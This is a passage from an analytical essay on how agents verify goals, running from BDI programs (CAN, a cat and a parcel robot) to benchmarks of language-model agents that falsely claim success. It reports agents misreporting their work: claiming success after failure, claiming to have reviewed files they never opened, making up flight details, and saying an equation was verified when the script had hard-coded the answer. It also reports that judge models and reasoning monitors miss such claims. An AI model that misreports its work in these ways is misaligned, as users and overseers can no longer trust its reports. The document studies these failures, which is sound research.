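### Beliefs that the plan writes

The hungry cat's program records every jump as a success without checking where the cat landed. In slightly simplified notation, this is its plan for a jump:

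```
jump(From, To) : location(From) & canjump(From, To)
   <- act(jump(From, To)); -location(From); +location(To).
```

CAN needs the last two steps because its rule for actions does not change beliefs. Without those steps, the cat would believe after every jump that it was still on the floor.

If the cat jumps for the table and falls short, its goal of reaching food still succeeds, and it moves on to its plan for eating:

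```
eatfood : foodat(X) & location(X)
   <- act(eatfood); -foodat(X); sated.

sated : hungry
   <- -hungry.
```

The context condition of `eatfood` holds because the cat believes it is where the food is. The interpreter runs the action, deletes the belief that there is food on the table, although the food is still there, and then deletes `hungry`. The cat's overall goal has the success condition `not(hungry)`, so the missed jump has now made a second goal succeed falsely.

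The overall goal would have this problem even if every jump worked, because nothing in the program measures hunger. The program removes the belief `hungry` at the last step of the plan for eating, so `not(hungry)` is true whenever that plan has completed. The cat's goal therefore looks declarative, but the agent ends it the same way as a procedural one. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues' belief `succeeded(g)`, which an agent adds when a plan completes without an error, carries the same information under a more accurate name.

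A programmer could make the same mistake with the parcel robot:

```
drop_off : true
   <- drive_to(room214); put_down;
      -at(parcel7, mailroom); +at(parcel7, room214).
```

In the earlier example, a scanner read "parcel 9", *s* stayed false, and the robot tried again. With this plan, the robot puts down parcel 9, records that parcel 7 has arrived and ends the goal as a success. CAN's check rule works correctly here, but it tests a belief that the plan itself has just written.

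Winikoff and colleagues suggest checking whether an action succeeded, but this check would not by itself prevent an agent from wrongly believing its goal achieved. CAN checks a condition by seeing whether it follows from the belief base, so the check helps only if something other than the plan, such as a sensor, has updated the relevant belief since the action ran.

### Beliefs from observation

The cat's program also contains an example of the remedy. The plan for finding food begins with `surveyterrain`, a step in which the cat looks around. In the worked example, the belief base contains no belief about food before this step and `foodat(table)` after it. If the table had been empty, the cat could still have completed the survey, but without adding that belief. Unlike `jump`, which always adds the same belief, `surveyterrain` adds beliefs that depend on what is there.

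The parcel robot can use its scanner in the same way:

```
drop_off : true
   <- drive_to(room214); put_down; scan(room214).
```

When the scanner reads a label P, it adds `at(P, room214)` and deletes any other location stored for that parcel. If the robot has brought parcel 9, the scan completes and *s* remains false.

A planner still needs predicted effects to search for a plan, and a robot may need them to choose its next step before a sensor reading arrives. The programmer can store a prediction under a different name, such as `expected(at(parcel7, room214))`, and test *s* only against observed facts. The robot can then also compare predictions with observations. If it expected parcel 7 and the scanner read parcel 9, the mismatch shows that a step went wrong and may help identify which one.

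A failed action can also change the world, so an agent's beliefs can become false even if it adds an action's expected effect only when the action succeeds. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), simulated robot arms attempted about 18,400 movements and other actions, of which 4,045 did not complete. In 2,783 of those, the simulation had already moved forward before the action stopped, so an object could have shifted or fallen. After such a failure, the agent has to look again, because its old beliefs may be as wrong as the predicted ones.

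Observation also relies on assumptions. The scanner reads labels, so it will report parcel 7 if a clerk has stuck that label on the wrong box. The robot must also observe after the last action that could affect *s*, and it must observe *s* itself. A sensor that detects an open gripper shows that the robot has let go of something, but not what it was or where it landed.

### The missing folder

A language-model agent can make the same assumption when it reads its context, although it has no plan that writes `+location(table)`. If the context contains a command to create a folder and no error message, the model may proceed as if the folder exists. It may even write "I have created the folder", which then stays in the context alongside real tool results.

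In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager writing as anuraag2601, reported a case of this kind in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the command line. According to Slashdot, he had asked the agent to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder, and then could not find the folder. The agent searched for the files without success, then told him that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted the later move commands as successful.

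Moving a file to a folder that does not exist may not cause an error. On common operating systems, the command can instead give the file the missing folder's name. If the agent then moves a second file to the same place, it may overwrite the first. A series of apparently successful moves could lose files this way, but this is only a possible explanation here. The diagnosis in Gupta's account is the model's own, made after it failed to find the files, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* likewise describes the events as reported and alleged.

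If the account is right, the agent could have caught the error with one command, by listing the parent directory after trying to create the folder. It needed to do this before the first move, because the moves were hard to undo. Listing the new folder at the end would have tested whether the goal was achieved, but too late to prevent the loss.

### Judging success from pictures

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents believe they have achieved a goal when they have not, using a benchmark named VIGIL with 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. They tested 20 multimodal models, which take images as well as text, and reported detailed results for ten.

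At each step, the model receives one picture from the robot's point of view and a text record of up to 20 earlier turns. It can move, look up or down, or act on an object by choosing a point in the picture. It can also end the episode by reporting a result, such as "success", "fail", "open" or "off". It is not told whether an action worked, where it is, or how close it is to the goal.

The tasks fall into eight kinds, with 125 episodes of each. The simplest are pointing at a named object and reporting whether something is open or switched on. Harder ones include finding an object out of view and operating it, or moving an obstacle first. An episode also ends if the model uses up its limit of between 5 and 40 steps.

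VIGIL gives each episode two scores:

```
W = 1   if the goal state holds in the simulator at the end
B = 1   if W = 1, the agent's last action is a report, and the report is correct
```

W therefore measures goal achievement, and B also requires a correct completion claim. The table gives the percentage of episodes with each score for four of the models, and counts of two kinds of error.

| Model | W | B | Goal reached, but no report | False reports of success |
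|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 4 of 577 episodes | 225 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 17 of 404 | 353 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 201 of 399 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 15 of 252 | 650 |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, but their B scores differ by 19.7 percentage points. In half of the episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it ran out of steps without reporting success. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around the house. Each of the ten models took 0.9 to 1.9 steps on average to make a correct report after the goal state first held, so models that recognised success generally did so quickly.

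Despite its higher B, Doubao falsely reported success 353 times, compared with 49 for InternVL. B does not reflect this difference because it is 0 whenever the goal is unachieved, whether the agent admits failure or claims success. An agent can therefore raise its B score by claiming success more readily. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores as if every episode had ended with a report of "success", InternVL's B rose from 17.4 to 29.1 per cent. Most other models' scores fell, partly because "success" is the wrong answer when the task is to report whether something is open or on.

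The difference between W and B can be misleading for the same reason. It is only 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4, but the model achieved few goals, so it had few chances to overlook one, and it falsely reported success in 650 of the 1,000 episodes. Chen and colleagues warn against using the difference alone to measure reliability, and they count false reports separately.

For each of the ten models, between 65 and 88 per cent of the false reports of success came at zero progress, meaning that the robot was no closer to the target than at the start, had changed no relevant object and had met no other part of the goal. The robot may still have acted, since an attempt with no effect also leaves progress at zero. The model might have assumed that such an attempt worked, misread the scene, or reported success simply to stop. Chen and colleagues say they cannot tell from the recorded behaviour whether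 a false report was a misjudgement or a default way to end the episode.

An agent can form a false belief about the goal state even when it has a good view of it. In one episode, the task was to say whether a microwave was open or closed, and the first picture showed it closed. Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4 answered that it was closed, but Doubao answered that it was open. A model has to interpret a picture before comparing it with the goal, whereas the parcel robot can directly store the fact it gets from a barcode scanner.

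The standard instructions warned the models not to report success based on appearances alone. When Chen and colleagues removed this two-sentence warning, W changed by at most 3.5 points and B by at most 4.8 across 20 versions of open-weight models. So the warning seems to have had little effect on the overall scores. Repeating the standard test with the same versions also gave similar results.

VIGIL's conditions are harsher than those many real robots face. A real robot can usually detect that it has hit a wall, and its operators may let it keep more than one picture. All the episodes used one simulator and one set of controls, so the error rates may not carry over to physical robots or other interfaces. Chen and colleagues also note that the compulsory report may cause errors that a simple stop command would not. The table also includes older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, which made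 the most false reports of the four and dates from May 2025.

### Telling the agent that a step failed

If agents make false reports because they assume their actions work, telling them when an action fails should reduce those reports. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding two signals after each action. One showed that the robot had tried to use an object from too far away, and the other showed that something was blocking its path. Neither signal showed whether the robot had achieved its goal.

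The table shows how the results changed, in percentage points of all episodes. False reports here include wrong answers such as "open" for a closed door.

| Model | W | B | False reports | Episodes without a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

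Gemini and Doubao reached the goal more often and nearly always reported the extra successes correctly. Their main difficulty had been carrying out the task, and the signals helped them detect failed steps and try something else.

Claude Sonnet 4 made many fewer false reports and took an average of 10.8 steps per episode instead of 6.8. But it reached the goal only slightly more often, and more of its episodes ended without a report. InternVL ran into obstacles about 7 times per episode instead of 12, but both of its scores barely improved, and it ended as many episodes as before without a report.

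So feedback on individual steps can prevent some false successes, but it cannot replace a test of the goal. A robot may have detected that it was close enough to the refrigerator and that nothing blocked its path, and still not have opened the door. It may also have opened the door without detecting that the task was complete. In both cases, the robot needs information about the door.

### Claims of success with a robot arm

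*CodeActionBench*, published in September 2026, tests newer models and gives them more information about their actions. A language-model agent controls a simulated two-armed robot by calling tools or writing short programs. The 25 tasks include stacking bowls, hanging a mug on a rack and opening a microwave. The agent sees camera images, and the tools report contacts and whether a movement completed. The agent does not receive the objects' exact positions.

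After each attempt, a hidden program called the verifier checks whether the task succeeded, but the agent never sees its finding. The verifier checks the final physical state in 21 tasks and whether a particular event occurred in the other four, such as ringing a bell. The agent can end an attempt by calling a tool named `done`, which has a field for stating whether the task succeeded. Lyu and colleagues can then compare the agent's claim with the verifier's result.

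Nine combinations of a model and a harness each made three attempts at every task. The best combination, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the Codex CLI harness, succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 37 with the benchmark's reference harness and in 34 with Claude Code.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
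| Successful attempts | 55 of 75 | 37 of 75 | 34 of 75 |
| Claimed success after succeeding | 54 of 55 | 36 of 37 | 30 of 34 |
| Claimed success after failing | 3 of 20 | 13 of 38 | 11 of 41 |
| Admitted failure after failing | 14 of 20 | 14 of 38 | 12 of 41 |
| Made no claim after failing | 3 of 20 | 11 of 38 | 18 of 41 |

All three combinations usually recognised success but were worse at recognising failure. GPT-6 Astra reported success in 15 per cent of its failed attempts, compared with 34 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in the reference harness and 27 per cent in Claude Code.

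Counting the failed attempts without a claim makes Claude Code look more accurate than it was. In all of these attempts, the agent reached a limit on tool calls or simulated time before it gave a verdict. Among the failed attempts with a verdict, the verdict was false in 3 of 17 for GPT-6 Astra, 13 of 27 for Opus 5 in the reference harness and 11 of 23 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. Both Opus combinations were wrong about nearly half of the failures they judged. This rate may not hold for the other failures, since an agent still working at the limit might have correctly reported that it was not finished.

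Some failures look much like successes to the agent. In 122 of the 491 failed attempts across all nine combinations, the agent had the object under control in the right place but then either missed the required state or reached it and lost it. For example, a bowl can be above another bowl but not properly stacked, even though every movement completed. In six more failures, only the gripper's final state was wrong. The instructions do not give the verifier's exact thresholds, so the agent and the verifier may judge close cases differently.

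These figures also have a narrow basis. Every task has a single fixed starting scene, so three attempts at a task test the same situation three times. Three false claims in 20 failures are compatible with a long-run rate from about 3 to 38 per cent, even assuming the attempts are independent. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also ran in different harnesses, so the models alone may not explain the difference between them. Lyu and colleagues did not test any of the agents on a physical robot.

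### How far to trust a success claim

A person who receives a success claim usually does not know whether the attempt failed. They need to know how many success claims are false, which is a different figure from how many failures lead to a false claim. For GPT-6 Astra, 3 of 57 success claims were false, or 5 per cent. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 13 of 49 in the reference harness and 11 of 41 in Claude Code, both about 27 per cent. (By coincidence, Claude Code had 41 failures and also made 41 success claims.)

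This share depends on how often the agent succeeds. Let *t* be the probability that the agent claims success after succeeding, and *u* the probability that it does so after failing. Then

true claims / false claims = (successes / failures) × (*t* / *u*).

For GPT-6 Astra, the first factor is 55/20 = 2.75 and the second is 0.982/0.15, or about 6.5, which gives a ratio of 18 true claims to every false one. For Opus 5 in the reference harness, the factors are 0.97 and about 2.8, which gives a ratio of 2.8.

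GPT-6 Astra's success claims are more trustworthy because it recognises a larger share of its failures and has fewer failures to misjudge. If it kept its values of *t* and *u* but succeeded only as often as Opus 5 did in the reference harness, about 14 per cent of its success claims would be false. If Opus 5 kept its own values but succeeded as often as GPT-6 Astra, its share of false success claims would fall from 27 to 11 per cent. An agent's claims can therefore become more trustworthy when it does the task better, even if its judgment of its own work does not improve.

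The same dependence makes claims on hard tasks less reliable. With GPT-6 Astra's values of *t* and *u*, the share of false success claims changes with the success rate as follows:

| Success rate | Success claims that are false |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 73% (as measured) | 5% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 10% | 58% |

These figures assume that *t* and *u* stay the same as tasks get harder. They may not, because failures on hard tasks may be more obvious, which lowers *u*, or harder to see, which raises it. But a person who has learned to trust an agent on easy tasks should expect its claims to be less reliable on hard ones, unless the agent also gets better at recognising failure.

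Claude Opus 5's success claims still carried some information. In the reference harness, 27 per cent of them were false, whereas an agent with the same success rate that claimed success after every attempt would have been wrong 51 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.6 Flash's claims were less reliable. In the same harness, it succeeded in 15 attempts and falsely claimed success in 19, so at least 56 per cent of its success claims were false.

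Agents that differ greatly in how readily they report success can make equally reliable success claims. VIGIL has seven kinds of task for which "success" is the correct report of an achieved goal. On these tasks, Gemini-3.1-Pro reported success in 98 per cent of the episodes in which it reached the goal and in 54 per cent of those in which it did not. For InternVL3.5-38B, the figures were 36 and 8 per cent. About a third of each model's success reports were false, because Gemini reached the goal more often and nearly always reported it, which offset its higher rate of false reports in failed episodes.

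Someone who checked only the success claims would find the two models equally reliable and would miss most of the goals InternVL achieved. If the harness restarted every episode that ended without a success claim, InternVL would often repeat work it had already done. The harness would retry a smaller share of Gemini's failures, because it would more often have accepted a false success claim.

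## Language-model agents that report success without it

Suppose the office building's language-model dispatcher receives the instruction "get parcel 7 to room 214 before noon". It looks up the parcel, sends a robot to the mailroom and then to room 214, and reads the robot's status, which is "idle, last job completed". It then replies, "Parcel 7 has been delivered to room 214." The reply contains no tool call, so the harness ends the run and forwards the reply to the person who asked.

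In CAN, finishing a plan, testing the goal and reporting the result are separate events. In the dispatcher, the model's last reply marks the end of the steps, replaces the goal test and reports the result. The run can end the same way even if the robot carried parcel 9.

The harness stores no condition it could check and find false, so nothing triggers it to restart the job. The instruction is still in the context, but only the model reads it. In older agents, the nearest equivalent to the model's report of success is van Riemsdijk and colleagues' belief `succeeded(g)`, which records only that a plan completed. The interpreter must still run every step before the agent holds that belief, whereas a language model can write that a task is done while items on its own to-do list are still open.

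### Letting the model judge

One may object that the dispatcher needs no stored condition, because the model can read the instruction and work out whether the goal is achieved. It could look up the parcel again, find "room 214, 11:40" and compare that with the request. It could also check whether it had carried out instructions that a programmer would struggle to write as a formula, such as "make this report easier to read". In Lyu and colleagues' tests with a simulated robot, the most successful agent reported most of its failures, so some models can already judge their own work fairly well.

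The basic loop permits such a check but does not require one. CAN's check rule runs on every goal, while the model may look up the parcel, rely on the robot's status or do neither. So the objection depends on how models behave. If it is right, their claims of success should closely match whether the goal was achieved. Testing this requires a record of the final state that the agent did not write. It also helps to know whether the agent had information that contradicted its claim, because better sensors and tools can correct only claims that were false for lack of information.

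### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' closing messages with the final state in tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. One language model plays the customer, and another is the agent, which has to follow a company's rules and can change records with its tools. A program scores each run 1 if the final state matches the task's specification and 0 otherwise. Advani used 9,876 published runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed in 1,730 runs.

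These failures were sorted by comparing each agent's closing message with two lists of phrases. The first list contains claims of completion, such as "successfully" and "all set", and the second contains admissions, questions and hand-overs, such as "I cannot" and "shall I proceed". Messages that matched only the first list counted as false successes (616), those that matched only the second counted as honest failures (753), and those that matched both or neither counted as ambiguous (361).

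| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

In one false success, an airline agent told the customer that it had updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of this.

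To check the phrase lists, Advani had human readers classify 200 of the failures, half from each of the two clear groups. The readers agreed with the lists in 91.5 per cent of cases. GPT-5, given the same definitions, agreed with the readers in 83.5 per cent. The check left out the ambiguous runs. If all of those were false successes, the overall share would be 56 per cent instead of 36.

The label also covers more than one kind of mistake. An agent might cancel a booking when the customer was entitled only to a change of date, and then report the cancellation. The report would be accurate, but the agent would have misjudged what the goal required, and the customer would still wrongly think the matter was settled.

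The share of failed runs in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, and was between 30 and 35 per cent for the two Anthropic models. A customer would care more about the share of success claims that are false. Assuming every successful run also ended with a claim of success, that share was about 7 per cent overall, 11 to 12 per cent in the airline and retail tasks, and below half a per cent in telecom.

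Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview writes out long reasoning before it acts. According to Advani, in the false successes the model did not check the state of the environment. It reasoned that the action should have worked, then told the customer that it had. These reasoning traces averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for the other models. They show that a model can reason at length about its success without testing it. They do not show that longer reasoning causes false claims, since the comparison is between different models.

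### Why telecom was different

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act, and can independently check whether the problem is fixed. If the agent wrongly says that a phone is working again, the customer has grounds to object before the conversation ends. This may be why only 3 per cent of the telecom failures were false successes.

Advani presents this as a hypothesis, because the benchmark has only one such domain, with 15 false successes. The tasks also differ in other ways, and failure may be more obvious to an agent fixing a device than to one issuing a refund. The phrase lists mention refunds, reservations and orders, so they may match claims in the airline and retail tasks more easily. That could explain only part of the difference, because even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would rise only to 21 per cent. A better experiment would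 run the same tasks with and without the customer's ability to check.

### Agents that never write "fail"

Advani's second set of runs uses AppWorld, where agents write code to do everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. An agent finishes by sending a message with a status field, which it sets to "success" or "fail", so identifying a claim of success does not depend on phrases. Separate tests then check the state of the apps.

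Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" 2,602 times across all their runs and never wrote "fail". Their status field therefore showed the harness only that the agent had stopped, much as an empty stack does. The other designs sometimes wrote "fail", so Advani measured false success in those. Of their 1,879 failed runs with a status, 1,425 (75.8 per cent) had the status "success".

In these two designs, all 454 runs with the status "fail" had failed, but so had 71 per cent of the 2,014 runs with the status "success". The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. However, using a newer model would not correct the status in an agent design that always sets it to "success".

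Agents that falsely claimed success tended to read a good deal of information, for instance by listing payments several times, without changing anything. Agents that admitted failure had more often tried the same change repeatedly, such as placing an order. Advani found this pattern in the features that best separated the two groups, but they don't show how many runs followed it. Reading without changing anything is also sometimes correct, because some tasks only require finding information.

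Agents falsely claimed success in 88 per cent of these failures on the easiest tasks and 70 per cent on the hardest. The share may be lower on the hardest tasks because agents notice failure more easily there. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls on average, while those that admitted failure had made 37. This suggests that some of the agents that claimed success stopped too early.

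### Asking a second model

A developer who distrusts the agent's own claim can ask another language model to read the run and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tried this with five models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each model gave a verdict and its confidence, which Advani turned into a suspicion score.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a suspicion score separates false successes from true ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

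No judge exceeded 0.65 on tau2-bench, even when Advani varied the instructions, for example by adding a checklist or asking the judge to go through the run turn by turn. The best result, 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's closing message. It scored 0.576 when it could. Three of the other four judges also did better without the message. Sonnet scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions, so a lack of information about the goal was not the main problem.

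The judges seem to have relied on the agent's own report. When Advani compared false successes with failures that the agents admitted, the AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, which means the judges tended to rate the admitted failures as more likely to be failures. An ideal judge would score about 0.5, because both groups had failed. Using such a judge to reward a model in training would favour hiding failures over admitting them.

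Advani also reports a best score of 0.54 for judges on AppWorld, but this score is a poor measure of their ability. The test contained only failed runs. The agent claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half, so a judge that perfectly identified whether the agent had completed the task would again have scored about 0.5.

Much simpler programs did better on tau2-bench. One counts the words and word pairs in the closing message, gives less weight to those common across runs, and combines the counts into a score using weights learned from labelled examples. On tasks outside its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.85. Two classifiers more complex than this one, including a neural network with 184 million parameters, scored about 0.83.

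These classifiers learn which wording tends to accompany failure, not whether a refund exists, and that wording depends on the business. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. Because phrases also defined the false successes, the classifiers might just have relearned the phrase lists. Advani tested this by training one on everything except the closing message, and its score fell only slightly, from 0.934 to 0.924. But in that test the same tasks could appear in both the training and the test data, so the classifier may partly have learned which tasks agents tend to fail.

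When each method could flag one run in ten for a person to review, the classifier found 72 per cent of the false successes and the best judge found 13 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the difference. Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false successes, as were 58 per cent of those the judge flagged, and for any test set

share of false successes = (share of flags that are right × share of runs flagged) / share of false successes found.

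This puts false successes at about 7 per cent of runs in the classifier's test set and 45 per cent in the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged one run in ten would find only 22 per cent of the false successes in the second set. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so the scores of about 0.83 and 0.64 are a fairer comparison. The AppWorld classifier scored higher, at 0.95, on the easier task of separating failed runs in which the agent reported success from those in which it reported failure. A harness can already do this by reading the status field.

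Advani recommends using the classifiers only to choose which runs a person should review, and checking the environment directly when more is at stake. Most of the judges were older models, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

### Claims that the agent's own record contradicts

An agent that wrongly reports a refund may have had no sign that the payment failed. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested claims for which the agent already had all the evidence. They gave each agent a set of files small enough to fit in the model's context and asked for a review, such as a security audit of a billing service or a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release. In the prompt, they also asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

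Smyth and colleagues tested whether the agent had opened every file. They counted a file as opened if at least one line found in no other file had reached the context of the agent or of any helper agent it had started. By this lenient standard, 774 of 1,140 runs by twelve models were incomplete. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each report with the list of unopened files.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
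|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All twelve | 774 of 1,140 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

These agents had not even completed the plan. They claimed to have read files they had never opened, although their context included a record of the files they had opened. This is stronger evidence against relying on a model's own judgment than a false belief about a database, because the agents could have caught the error without any further observation. They may have lost track of a long record, so the false claims do not show that they meant to mislead anyone.

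The false claims could also hide missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed 77 per cent, but their readers knew the review was partial.

Chen and colleagues left open why agents make false reports. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may encourage them. If a grader sees only a convincing summary, it rewards a claim of completion as much as completed work, and the claim takes less effort. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful, and that it then trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change,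 still claimed a complete review in 48 per cent of their incomplete runs. Without results for o3 on the same tasks, it is unclear how much the training helped.

The benchmark has only five scenarios, which its designers made demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. The rates should therefore not be applied to easier or very different work.

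### Correct results by improper steps

A harness that tested the final state would catch many false successes, but it could still accept a run that reached the right state in an unacceptable way. Suppose the dispatcher gets parcel 7 to room 214 by sending the robot through a laboratory that is closed to robots. The run would satisfy the success condition `at(parcel7, room214)`, which doesn't specify the route.

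Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such a result a corrupt success. They studied the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and counted a success as proper only if the run also met all six of their further requirements. The agent had to follow the company's policy, state it correctly, perform the actions it claimed to have performed, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions.

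| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: proper successes | Airline: all successes | Airline: proper successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27 and 78 per cent of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking when only final states were judged, but lower when corrupt successes were excluded.

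Many of these violations were false statements, so an agent can bring about the right state and still misinform the customer about it. Mistral-Large-3 made up flight details and miscalculated refunds. GPT-5 repeatedly promised to take an action the customer had agreed to, then did not make the tool call. Every violation counts equally toward the score, whether it is a misquoted rule or a forbidden cancellation, so the figures do not show how many of the successes would have done serious harm.

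GPT-5 judged whether these requirements were met. Advani's judges did poorly, but Cao and colleagues asked GPT-5 about specific violations and gave it both the company's policy and the correct solution. They then read all 131 airline successes that it had marked as corrupt and confirmed about 94 to 95 per cent of them for each model. This check shows that the judge raised few false alarms, but not how many violations it missed.

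They also found errors in the benchmark. The simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent could not carry it out, and the benchmark counted some of these runs as successes by accident. In other cases, the database check rejected a legitimate way of handling the request. If tau2-bench has similar flaws, a few of Advani's false successes may have been real successes.

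### When one agent relies on another's claim

In a system of several agents, one agent may treat another's claim of completion as fact. Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified failures in such systems in a taxonomy called MAST. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST draws on 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks and has 14 kinds of failure, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification.

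*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists three verification failures: premature termination, in which the agent stops before *s* is true; no or incomplete verification, in which it tests only part of *s* or none of it; and incorrect verification, in which it tests *s* and gets the wrong answer. The taxonomy also includes failure to recognise when a task is complete, but classifies it as a system design problem. According to *Maat* (2026), the published percentages differ between revisions of the taxonomy, so its categories are more useful here than its rates.

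*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better base models will not be enough to fix all these failures. A classification of past failures cannot establish this alone, since later models may fail less often in these ways. Smyth and colleagues' newer experiment with six Claude and GPT models provides some support. When a review was incomplete, the more capable models in each family were no more likely to disclose the gap. Requiring agents to delegate to helpers made them more likely to open every file, but when a review was still incomplete, 83 to 100 per cent of the reports did not disclose it, depending on the model.

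A harness cannot rely on error messages to detect such failures. In the tests reported in *MAESTRO* (2026), about 75 per cent of failures in multi-agent systems were silent, meaning that the system produced a plausible but unusable answer without raising an error.

### What developers have measured

Developers have begun to publish figures on false claims by their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 draws on 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 inside the company. In 16 (1.8 per cent), the model reported work as done or verified when it was not. In one case, it rebuilt a workflow for revenue reports and told the user that it was "verified end-to-end", although it had run only static checks and had never run the workflow. The workflow failed as soon as the user tried it.

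In another 41 uses, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In one of these, the goal test was too narrow. Mythos 5 was monitoring a software release and reported that the release was healthy, but it had searched for only one type of error while about 77,000 errors of another type accumulated. It later repeated a helper agent's claim about the cause without noticing that the alert had started before the release.

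The 1.8 per cent cannot be compared directly with Advani's 36 per cent or Smyth and colleagues' 53 per cent. It is a share of all uses, including those where the work was finished, whereas theirs are shares of failed or incomplete runs. Anthropic also used Claude to find the problems in the transcripts, and Claude may have missed some.

Anthropic also tests reporting separately from the work itself. It gives the model the record of a coding job that contains clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, and asks it to summarise what it did. The records come from training runs in which the original model had misled the user. Earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than the other versions. Anthropic cautions that the records are shorter than those in which such failures occur in practice.

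OpenAI estimates in its GPT-5.6 system card that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresents completed work about 30 per cent less often than GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. It based this figure on simulations in which both models continued real conversations. The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI used a loose threshold for statistical significance and did not correct for testing many behaviours at once. Simulated rates for GPT-5.5 also typically differed from actual rates by a factor of 1.5, about the size of the reported improvement, although comparing two simulations should cancel some of that error.

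OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" in coding work among the usually low-severity misbehaviours. But in one internal case, GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. When the user questioned this, the model found that the script had assigned the known answer, and that the integral it was supposed to compute had never produced that result. This is the same error as writing `at(parcel7, room214)` into the belief base from within a delivery plan, without confirming that the parcel is there.

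A monitor that reads only a model's reasoning can miss a false claim in the model's final reply. In tests with broken tools or impossible coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol often recognised the problem in its reasoning and sometimes planned to be open about it, but could still present unverified work as complete in its final reply.

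## Giving language-model agents an explicit goal condition

The office building's dispatcher ended its run as soon as the model wrote that parcel 7 was in room 214. A harness could instead store the condition "the parcel register lists parcel 7 in room 214" and keep the model working until something confirms that the condition holds. Some coding agents now do this. OpenAI added a `/goal` command to its agent Codex on 30 April 2026, as Willison reported in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Code has a command of the same name. The two commands look similar to the user, but in Codex the working model decides whether it has achieved the goal, while in Claude Code a second model decides.

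### Claude Code's evaluator

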